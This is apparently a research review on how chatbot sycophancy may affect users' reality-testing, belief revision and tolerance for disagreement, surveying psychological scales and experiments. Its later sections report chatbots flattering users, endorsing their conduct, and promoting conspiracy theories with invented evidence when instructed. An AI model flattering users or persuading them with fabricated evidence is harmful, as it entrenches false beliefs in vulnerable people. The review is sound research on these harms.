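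The most direct questionnaire is the reality-testing scale of the Inventory of Personality Organization (IPO-RT). It has 20 statements, including one about being unable to tell whether something is true or only wished for. People rate each statement from 1 (never true) to 5 (always true), so totals range from 20 to 100, with higher totals meaning more difficulty with reality-testing. Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Inventory of Personality Organization-Reality Testing Subscale*, analysed the answers of 652 people. The items fell into four clusters: hallucinations, delusional thinking, trouble reading social cues, and confusion about one's own feelings and sensations. The items also reflected one general tendency, so Dagnall and colleagues recommend using the total.

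The questionnaire is better suited to large trials than to checking on an individual. In an earlier study, people answered it twice, four weeks apart, and their two scores correlated at 0.73, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Because scores fluctuate that much, one user's total would have to rise by nearly one and a half standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) before anyone could be confident of a real change. In a group of 500, these fluctuations largely cancel out, so a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in the average would be noticeable.

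The Peters Delusions Inventory (PDI) covers odd beliefs in more detail. It asks 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether magazines or television ever seem to address you personally. For each yes, people rate from 1 to 5 how distressing the idea is, how much they think about it and how firmly they believe it. *The neurobiology of schizotypy* explains these ratings by quoting the psychologist Emmanuelle Peters, who said "It is not what you believe but how you believe it". Distress separates clinical delusions from harmless odd beliefs better than the number of beliefs does.

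So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, gave the PDI to 28 patients with delusions and 67 volunteers in Hong Kong who had no personal or family history of mental illness. They used a cut-off of eight beliefs, which 74% of patients with psychosis and 21% of healthy people had reached in earlier research. More than half of the volunteers reached it, and those who did reported more odd beliefs on average (10) than the patients (7). Even if the earlier rates held, the cut-off would be a poor way to find psychosis among chatbot users. If 1 user in 100 had a psychotic disorder, screening 10,000 users would flag 74 people who had one and 2,079 who did not.

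Averages also vary greatly between samples. The Hong Kong volunteers reported an average of 7.5 odd beliefs, while healthy people in an American study (Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues' *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, 2026) reported 1.7. A study of chatbot users needs its own comparison group because the same users could look ill or well depending on which published average they were compared with.

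A delusional spiral could also be hard to see in the PDI's total score, which runs from 0 to 336. If someone's ratings for conviction and preoccupation on a single belief both rise from 2 to 5, the total goes up by only six points, so researchers would have to look at the ratings for that belief.

#### Screening for psychosis risk

The Prodromal Questionnaire, Brief Version (PQ-B), looks for early signs of psychosis. It asks about 21 experiences, such as familiar surroundings seeming strange or unreal, and how distressing they are. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 25 that included the PQ-B. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 (28%) scored above the usual cut-off. Far fewer than that will ever develop a psychotic disorder, so a high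 score is only a reason for a clinician to look more closely.

#### A new scale for chatbot-related delusions

Buck and Maheux also wrote a questionnaire about AI, the Generative AI Aberrant Thoughts and Experiences Scale (GAATES). People rate how much they agree with each of 16 statements, from 1 to 5. Some statements describe suspicions about AI, for example that it tries to control their behaviour. Others describe using AI in a way that could feed a delusion, such as "AI has shown me how others are trying to control my actions". A quarter of the people above the PQ-B cut-off agreed with that statement, compared with 6% of the rest.

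The evidence for the scale comes from this one survey. The items were highly consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum), and the total correlated with PQ-B scores at 0.40. But among the large majority of people, who were below the cut-off, the correlation was only 0.11. The scale may therefore be of little use for comparing ordinary users.

Buck and Maheux acknowledge that part of the overall correlation may also come from overlap between the questionnaires. Someone who feels watched will report it on both, whether or not AI use contributed to the feeling. Researchers on paranormal belief had a similar problem. Dagnall and colleagues recount that the psychologist Harvey Irwin switched to the IPO-RT because an earlier reality-testing questionnaire contained paranormal items, which could have inflated its correlation with paranormal belief.

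People can agree with some GAATES statements without being delusional. For example, a critic of the technology industry could agree that "AI systems use data from their users to influence world events", as 27% of the higher-risk group and 11% of the others did. The scale also has no statement about AI being conscious, which was the most common theme among the delusions in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a collection of 185 reports from users and people who knew them. Before using the GAATES to track change, researchers would need to give it to the same people twice and compare the scores with clinicians' judgements.

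#### Ratings by clinicians

For the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), a clinician interviews a patient and rates 30 symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). Seven are "positive" symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations, seven are "negative" ones such as social withdrawal, and 16 are general ones such as anxiety. A trained interviewer can notice a delusion that the patient regards as plain fact. But the interview takes time, and nearly all healthy users would score close to the minimum.

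The Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales (PSYRATS) are more useful for tracking one belief. In Halverson and colleagues' study, patients summed up their main delusion in a sentence, such as "my neighbor is monitoring me through cameras in my home". They then answered six questions about how much they thought about it, how much it distressed them, how sure they were of it and how much it disrupted their lives. The researchers also asked them how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, that they were mistaken.

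None of these ratings measures what a chatbot contributed. Dohnány and colleagues suggest interview questions about this, including "Has the chatbot confirmed unusual experiences or beliefs that others have questioned?" The clinician then asks how this affected the patient's confidence. Clinicians can use the answers to guide treatment, but researchers cannot yet use them to measure change because there is no scoring system.

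### Belief revision

The simplest way to study belief revision is to ask people what they think before and after a conversation. In *Search or Chat*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) assigned 194 people a debated topic, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, listed arguments for and against, and explained their position. They then researched the topic with a chatbot or a search engine and repeated all three tasks. The lists help distinguish people who learned something from people who only came to feel more strongly. Chatbot users and search engine users did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they gave or how well they reasoned.

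A before-and-after rating shows that a belief changed, but not whether the change was justified. If someone becomes more certain that their partner is selfish, the researcher usually cannot know whether that is an improvement. Laboratory tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter controls the evidence. Examples include Batista and Griffiths's number-guessing game and the older, simpler beads task.

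#### The beads task

The experimenter shows the participant two jars, one with 85% orange beads and 15% black beads, and the other with the reverse. The experimenter then secretly picks a jar and draws beads from it one at a time, returning each bead before the next draw. After each bead, the participant can say which jar it came from or ask for another.

Before the first draw, each jar has a 50% chance of being the right one. If the first bead is orange, the chance that it came from the mostly orange jar is 85%. If the second is orange too, Bayes' rule gives

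0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 97%

In the beads task, a person sees beads drawn from one of two equally likely jars, one with 85% orange beads and the other with 15%, and decides which jar they come from. One orange bead makes the mostly orange jar 85% likely, a second raises that to about 97%, and a third to 99.5%. Psychologists usually call it "jumping to conclusions" when someone decides after one or two beads. Someone who stops after the first accepts a 15% risk of error when they could ask to see more beads. Stopping after two is much easier to defend, because the risk has fallen to about 3%.

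In a harder version the proportions are 60:40. One bead justifies only 60% confidence, and two of the same colour justify 69%. Passing 97% takes nine more beads of one colour than of the other. In the fixed order that So and Kwok used for this version, the first two beads had different colours, so anyone who decided after the second bead had only a 50% chance of being right.

On the easier version of the beads task, 93% of So and Kwok's patients decided after two beads or fewer, compared with 53% of healthy volunteers with few odd beliefs and 20% of those with many. People with more odd beliefs were therefore not consistently hastier, so a chatbot could give users more odd beliefs without making them decide on less evidence.

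The task also measures more than reasoning style. In So and Kwok's easier sequence, orange beads were in the majority throughout, so deciding early could not by itself produce a wrong answer. Yet 6 of the 28 patients chose the wrong jar, perhaps because they had misunderstood the task. Halverson and colleagues used a similar game with fish from two lakes and found that how soon patients decided was related mainly to their general cognitive ability.

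The beads task may miss the problem that Chandra and colleagues describe, because their simulated user would get a perfect score and could still spiral into false beliefs. A better test might have a helper choose which beads to show, favouring the participant's latest guess. Researchers could then see whether heavy chatbot users are slower than others to discount the helper's choices.

#### The test of bias against disconfirming evidence

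Another task measures whether people give up an explanation when new facts make it less likely. Participants read about a situation and rate how plausible four explanations are. They then learn two more facts, one at a time, and rate the explanations again after each. One explanation is true, one is absurd throughout, and two are "lures" that seem plausible at first but less so after the new facts.

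Suppose a person first learns that a man is carrying a television out of a house at night. Burglary is a lure, an explanation that seems plausible at first but that later facts undermine. The person should find it less plausible on learning that a woman is holding the door for him, and very implausible on learning that a removal van is waiting with the couple's furniture. Someone who still finds burglary plausible at the end has failed to take in the evidence.

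Halverson and colleagues gave six such scenarios to 75 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 70 healthy people. The patients were worse at using the new facts. Patients who had the most trouble doing this also tended to be surer of their delusions, although this link narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The task is closer than the beads task to the reasoning a sycophantic chatbot might affect, but its scenarios involve strangers, so a user could judge the man with the television sensibly and still refuse to reconsider a theory about their own neighbours.

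### Tolerance for disagreement

The communication researchers Jason Teven, Virginia Richmond and James McCroskey published the Tolerance for Disagreement Scale in 1998. Respondents rate how much they agree with general statements, for example that they prefer groups where everyone shares their beliefs.

The scale's statements are general, so it could miss a loss of tolerance limited to subjects the user has discussed with the chatbot. A 2020 questionnaire on receptiveness to opposing views, by the psychologist Julia Minson and colleagues, focuses more on reactions, such as getting angry when listening to the other side. Researchers could ask the same questions about one issue that a user often discusses with the chatbot and one that they never do.

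A short intellectual humility scale by the psychologist Mark Leary and colleagues includes a statement about reconsidering one's opinions when new evidence appears. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen measured intellectual humility as a lasting trait, but only after people had used the chatbot or search engine, so their design cannot show whether the task made anyone more or less humble.

All these questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves. In some experiments, researchers instead present a quarrel and ask participants how willing they are to repair it. Researchers could get an even more direct measure by observing an actual disagreement and recording how long someone stays in it, whether they interrupt, and whether they want to speak to the other person again.

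### What the user was exposed to

The simplest measure of exposure is time. In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated participants' daily minutes of use from the messages they exchanged with ChatGPT. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individuals ranging from 1 to 28. These estimates are more reliable than memory, but they do not show what people talked about, so some researchers also code individual messages.

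Why people use chatbots also matters, because several theories of withdrawal from other people depend on it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a scale that separates four motives: escape, company, entertainment and getting things done. One escape item is "I use AI as a way to escape from family, friends, or other problems".

#### Dependence and problematic use

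Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with questions about craving for another person, reworded to be about the chatbot. They used a separate scale for problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life. They took the first readings after a week of use, so the trial could not detect changes in the first few days.

Researchers have not agreed on a measure of dependence. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), a study of one scale, lists three rival scales from 2025 alone. It is also doubtful whether these scales capture what users mean by dependence. A typical item is "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". The young adults studied in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) disagreed, on average, with the items on such scales, and their answers did not match their own accounts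 of being dependent.

A strong bond with a chatbot need not be harmful. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) introduced a scale of emotional bonding with AI and found that people with higher scores also reported more flourishing in connection with AI (a correlation of 0.53). Participants were surveyed only once, so the result does not show that bonding helps. But researchers who count every sign of attachment as dependence could record a benefit as a harm.

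#### How sycophantic the chatbot was

Two people can each spend an hour a day with a chatbot and meet very different amounts of flattery. Most tests of sycophancy check whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer under pressure, which is no help with a conversation about a divorce. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a measure that needs no correct answer. A rater reads a conversation and scores the chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight statements, which cover three facets:

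- Uncritical agreement has three items, including whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions (scored in reverse).
- Obsequiousness also has three, including "Showed excessive flattery".
- Excitement has two, including "Was enthusiastic about the conversation".

Rehani and colleagues validated the scale in three studies with 877 raters. In the second and third, people read conversations with chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The agreeable chatbots scored much higher, with effect sizes (d) of 2.32 and 1.57. An effect size of this kind is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores, and 0.8 counts as large. The difference in excitement was much smaller, at about 0.5.

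Raters trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, while uncritical agreement made almost no difference to trust. They also found chatbots that agreed uncritically more empathetic. A company could therefore make its chatbot more trusted by removing only the obvious flattery, even if the chatbot still agreed with everything.

In a fourth study, three language models used the scale to rate 838 conversations. Their ratings of the two kinds of chatbot differed even more than people's had, with effect sizes from 4.5 to 5.1. Rehani and colleagues take this as evidence that automated raters can do the work of human ones. The excitement ratings give some reason to doubt this. Human raters in the second study gave the agreeable chatbots 3.9 and the challenging ones 3.5, but GPT-4 gave them 4.9 and 2.8. The models may have rated every item from one overall impression.

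The scale also cannot distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement, so a chatbot that sides with a user who is right may get a high score for uncritical agreement. Another limit is that the raters were reading other people's conversations. Rehani and colleagues point out that the person receiving the praise may not notice it, since agreement with one's own opinion can look like good sense.

### Where the gaps are

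The table lists chatbot studies that have used each instrument. Such studies may still exist for instruments marked "None known", particularly the general psychological tests, which researchers in many fields use.

| Capacity | Instrument | Chatbot studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reality-testing | IPO-RT | None known |
| | PDI | *The Dynamics of Delusion* cites it |
| | PQ-B and GAATES | Buck and Maheux, in a single survey |
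| | PANSS and PSYRATS | None known |
| Belief revision | Before-and-after ratings | Yu and Karatoprak Ersen |
| | Beads task; disconfirming-evidence test | None known |
| Tolerance for disagreement | Tolerance for Disagreement Scale | None known |
| | Receptiveness to opposing views | None known |
| | Intellectual humility | Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, after the task only |
| Exposure | Message logs | Fang and colleagues; Moore and colleagues |
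| | Dependence and problematic use | Fang and colleagues |
| | Social Sycophancy Scale | Rehani and colleagues, with outside raters |

Researchers have measured chatbot use and attachment to chatbots more than the capacities that such use might change. This gap is widest for psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

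### What self-reports miss

A questionnaire about losing touch with reality works only if the person can still notice the loss. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 40.5% of the reports described a loss of insight, meaning the person no longer recognised that anything was wrong. Question wording can add to the problem. Many PDI items ask whether it ever feels "as if" something strange were happening. Someone who is certain that a newsreader is sending them messages may truthfully answer no, because they believe it is really happening. This could be one reason why So and Kwok's patients reported fewer odd beliefs than some healthy volunteers.

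People can also overrate their own open-mindedness. Halverson and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on how readily they question their own judgement. The patients rated themselves higher than the healthy group did, even though they were worse at using new evidence in the tasks. They had recently been in hospital, where treatment may have taught them to describe their beliefs more cautiously. Among the patients, questionnaires on thinking habits and tests of belief updating also measured largely separate things. A chatbot user who reports becoming more open-minded may therefore be no better at changing their mind.

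Asking relatives helps, and about half of the 185 reports came from someone other than the user. But relatives see only part of a person's life, and researchers still have to interpret their accounts. When researchers coded the reports independently, their agreement was moderate to good, depending on the feature (a kappa of 0.44 to 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Stated intentions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. The average effect was 0.66 on intentions but only 0.36 on behaviour. If a conversation with a chatbot makes someone less willing to apologise to a friend, the effect on whether they actually apologise may well be smaller, and it may disappear when the friend rings the next day.

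Small changes in healthy users are also hard to detect because many of them start at the bottom of the scale. More than half of the healthy people in Halverson and colleagues' study reported no odd beliefs on the PDI, so they had no conviction ratings that could change. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 after the first week on a scale that starts at 1. It had plenty of room to rise but hardly any to fall, so the trial could have missed a benefit.

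Researchers could avoid much of this by letting new users name a belief that matters to them, such as that a sibling resents them or that a business idea will work. Every week, users would rate how sure they were, how much they thought about it and how likely they were to be mistaken. After a month, the researchers could show them relevant evidence and record whether the ratings changed.

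## Experiments on belief and certainty after one conversation

Most experiments on chatbots and belief use a single conversation. People say what they think and how sure they are, talk to a randomly assigned chatbot for a few minutes, and answer the same questions again. In some experiments people became more certain of mistaken ideas, while in others their answers hardly changed or they partly gave up a false belief.

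### The number-rule game

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested sequences that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. These sequences always passed, because the real rule was only that the numbers increase. People took the results as confirmation of a guess that was too narrow.

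Batista and Griffiths adapted the game for 557 online participants. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied a sequence, and players stated their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The study took about five minutes, and 504 players gave a final guess. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of five versions of the chatbot.

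| Version | What the chatbot did | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed even numbers from a prepared list, whatever the player had guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Showed even numbers that broke the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the player's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Showed even numbers that fitted the player's guess | 8.4% |
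| Default | Ran the game with no instructions about sequences or manner | 5.9% |

Players who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths had also predicted a difference between disconfirming and confirming sequences, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Perhaps players can too easily adjust their guess to fit a single counterexample. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two", but a player can switch to "going up by the same amount each time". Random even numbers rule out many narrow guesses at once.

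Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 with random ones. Most players were wrong, so lower confidence was usually the right response. Among players who never found the rule, confidence still rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

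Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot inflated confidence about as much as one told to confirm every guess. The evidence is fairly weak, because they counted the two effects as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.3 points, and both chatbots raised confidence by less than that.

Players also dropped out at different rates, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. The missing players may have been unusually frustrated or unusually sure of themselves, but their absence cannot explain the main result. If every missing player in the random group had kept their original confidence, the group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points.

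The game is abstract, and nobody has much reason to care about the answer. A more practical experiment had a similar result. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave novices a technical problem and a chatbot that was either high or low in sycophancy. The novices rated their confidence in a set of statements about the subject before and after. Those with the less sycophantic chatbot moved more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct.

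### Political opinions and self-regard

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, on opinions that people already held. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, another with a chatbot told to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

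*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These shifts are small. On a 100-point scale, someone who supported gun control at 80 would move to about 83 after talking to the validating chatbot.

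The chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. This result matters because few people tell their chatbot to agree with them. The second experiment tested GPT-5 with 1,019 people on three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated validation from information. Some chatbots gave facts while agreeing or disagreeing, and others agreed or disagreed without giving any. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

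Rathje and colleagues also found that after a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Batista and Griffiths also assume in their model that people mistake sycophantic chatbots for unbiased ones.

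### Studies in which sycophancy did not push people further

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found no such push. They asked 200 people to discuss proposals for stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one version had instructions to be mildly sycophantic, another had instructions to be strongly sycophantic, and the default version had none of these instructions.

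Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions. The figure was 36.1% with the objective version of the chatbot and 38.9% with the strongly sycophantic one. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Neither measure differed significantly between the four versions. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the rise in confidence may have come just from spending time on the subject.

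Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default one, but the overall comparison of the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more agreement always increases certainty. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed shifts as small as those Rathje and colleagues reported.

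Attitudes also ended up much the same in both groups when Yu and Karatoprak Ersen compared a chatbot with a search engine. About two-thirds of participants in each group kept their original rating (66.3% with the chatbot and 67.7% with the search engine), and average certainty afterwards was 4.37 and 4.36 out of 5, respectively. Participants were told to research a public debate, and both tools gave them fairly full information. Someone who wants support in a quarrel may ask a chatbot very different questions.

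In the broadest test, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30. Most were for real money, and they included investing, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or went straight to their decision.

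Across the 30 tasks, talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned towards sharing a lot and those who leaned towards sharing little by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no conversation. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, the gap should have widened, because on average 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. By a lenient statistical standard (p < 0.10), choices moved closer together in ten tasks and further apart in one.

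The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it did not push choices further apart than they were without any conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome, and 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

Participants nevertheless became more confident that they had made the best decision. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Tasks about personal preferences have no correct answer to check against, so the extra confidence there could come from either insight or reassurance.

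Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for it. A person used to hearing two supporting reasons for every objection learns little from the same mix, but takes notice when objections outnumber reasons. If so, slanted advice can still be informative, and sycophancy misleads users only when it exceeds what they are used to. This could explain why Rathje and colleagues found a significant shift in attitudes with a chatbot told to validate people but not with the standard one.

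The explanation that people allow for flattery from AI has some support. People who used AI at least weekly, and so may have learned to do this, moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. But frequent users also differ from other people in many other ways. And it is easier to change one's mind about a hypothetical company's earnings than about a former husband, so the tasks gave participants little reason to defend their first thoughts.

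### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The largest changes in belief come from chatbots that argue. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still present two months later. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports the effect sizes as 0.79 and 1.15, while most earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had modest effects.

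Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two new experiments with 2,193 American believers in conspiracy theories to find out why the conversations worked, removing one possible cause at a time. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence could do little to weaken such beliefs because people hold them for other reasons, such as distrust of officials or loyalty to a group.

In the first experiment, the usual conversation lowered average belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The variations had these results:

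- When the chatbot tried to inform people instead of persuading them, belief fell by 11.6 points.
- Replies about half as long lowered it by 13.8 points.
- Presenting the exchange as a debate lowered it by 11.9 points.
- Telling people beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds lowered it by 9.1 points.
- When the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

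Only the version without evidence had a clearly different effect from the usual conversation. The researchers could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so tone or length may still have had smaller effects.

In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the usual conversation and by 1.4 points in a control group who talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a back-and-forth exchange or growing rapport.

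Average belief in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on the scale, so the average participant still leaned towards it. But 23% of those who started on the believing side ended on the disbelieving side, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The conversations also reduced belief among people whose friends and family shared the theory. The effect was somewhat larger among people who trusted AI, but even among those with low trust, belief fell by about 11 points more than in the control group.

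Many people with firm and unusual beliefs respond to evidence when a person or chatbot addresses their actual reasons for holding those beliefs.

### Arguing for the false belief

Conversations with a chatbot can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. The chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly.

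Standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories as readily as against them, and about as effectively. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

In the first two experiments, participants also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and they thought its arguments were stronger. This is probably because that chatbot supported an idea they already found plausible.

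Some results did favour the truth. In the first experiment, belief changed by 40 points or more in 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Afterwards the researchers told misled participants what had happened and had a chatbot rebut the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%.

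In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11 points, but arguments for them raised it by only 4.6. Under this instruction, the chatbot often failed to make the case for a theory and sometimes argued against it.

When GPT-4o did make the case, it still had 64% of the effect of the unrestricted version. It could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. This experimentally supports part of the argument by Chandra and colleagues, whose truthful but sycophantic chatbot misled simulated users by selecting facts. But GPT-4o was instructed to persuade, while their simulated chatbot agreed with whatever the user had just said.

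The fourth experiment compared newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when they were told to promote it and allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Two people with the same suspicion could therefore form opposite impressions after talking to different chatbots.

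### What decides the direction

In these experiments, people mostly moved towards the side that the chatbot's evidence supported, and praise and warmth influenced their beliefs less. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that removing evidence eliminated most of the chatbot's effect on conspiracy beliefs, and Rathje and colleagues found that agreement made attitudes more extreme only when it came with facts. In the number game, players found the rule slightly more often with the agreeable chatbot than with the default one.

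An experiment using spoken conversations also suggests that flattery and persuasion are separate. For *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recruited 616 people in Britain. Most talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, while a control group recorded their own views. Opinions moved towards whichever position the chatbot was instructed to hold, and moved further when that position was that feminism had not gone far enough. They also moved towards that position when the chatbot had no assigned view.

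The chatbot's manner was sycophantic in nearly all the conversations. Sycophancy was linked to how people experienced the conversation, but not to how much their opinions changed. A chatbot can evidently praise users while leading them away from their original view. However, Frantzi and colleagues had few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison and did not randomly assign sycophancy, so their result is weaker evidence than the results of the experiments that varied facts and praise separately.

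This suggests that a companion chatbot can be sympathetic without entrenching a belief. If someone says that their sister is avoiding them, the chatbot can say that this must hurt, and then either list signs that the sister is angry or point out that she has a new baby and has stopped answering everyone. Both replies are equally warm, but the first should strengthen the user's belief and the second should weaken it.

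Correction may be harder in a case like this than with a conspiracy theory. A chatbot can draw on a large public record about the moon landings, but it usually has only the user's account of the sister. It can support the user's suspicion without any outside facts. None of these experiments compared correction and confirmation on private matters, where the results could be less favourable to the truth.

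When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled their four experiments, they found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views, age and religiosity made no reliable difference.

### From one conversation to months of use

The effect of repeated validating chats depends on how much of each shift in attitude remains by the next conversation. If each chat makes an attitude 2.68 points more extreme and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next, the total levels off at about 5 points. If only a tenth fades, it levels off at about 27. The same small laboratory effect could therefore be trivial or serious after several months. Multiplying 2.68 points by the number of conversations ignores this fading, and would make an attitude 80 points more extreme after 30 chats, which is clearly unrealistic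 for most people.

Little is known about how quickly the effects of sycophancy fade. Batista and Griffiths, Conlon and Schwardmann, and Naveed and Fain all took their final measurements during or straight after the session. The 2024 conspiracy conversations showed that one exchange can change a belief for months. But those participants were given specific counterevidence they could remember, and a user who has only received agreement may have less to remember.

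Lasting corrections do not necessarily make people better at judging new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI reduced false beliefs but did not give people a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones. A companion user could have many mistakes corrected over a year and still depend on the chatbot to catch new ones.

Repetition could also change how people respond. They might learn to discount a chatbot that always agrees, which would fit the finding that frequent users were more resistant. Or they might come to trust it more, and trust made people easier to influence. Because people choose how much they use AI, researchers would have to assign participants to use the same kind of chatbot for weeks and measure their beliefs repeatedly to find out which happens.

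The experiments also leave out much of what might sustain a false belief over months. The researchers usually chose the subject, ended the conversation after a few minutes and, where they had deliberately misled people, corrected the falsehood at once. A companion user can raise the same suspicion every night with a chatbot that may remember the earlier conversations. The participant who became 99% sure about chemicals from aircraft had held that conviction for only minutes before the researchers corrected it. Someone who has lost friends over a belief, or spent their savings on it, may find it much harder to give up.

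## Experiments on conflict with other people after one conversation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots endorse what users say they have done, including in quarrels with other people. They then tested how an endorsement affects people's view of a conflict and their willingness to repair it.

### How often chatbots side with the user

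Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of messages to 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The first set contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, which Reddit users or advice columnists had also answered. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the user's conduct, 87% of the models' replies approved, compared with 39% of the human ones.

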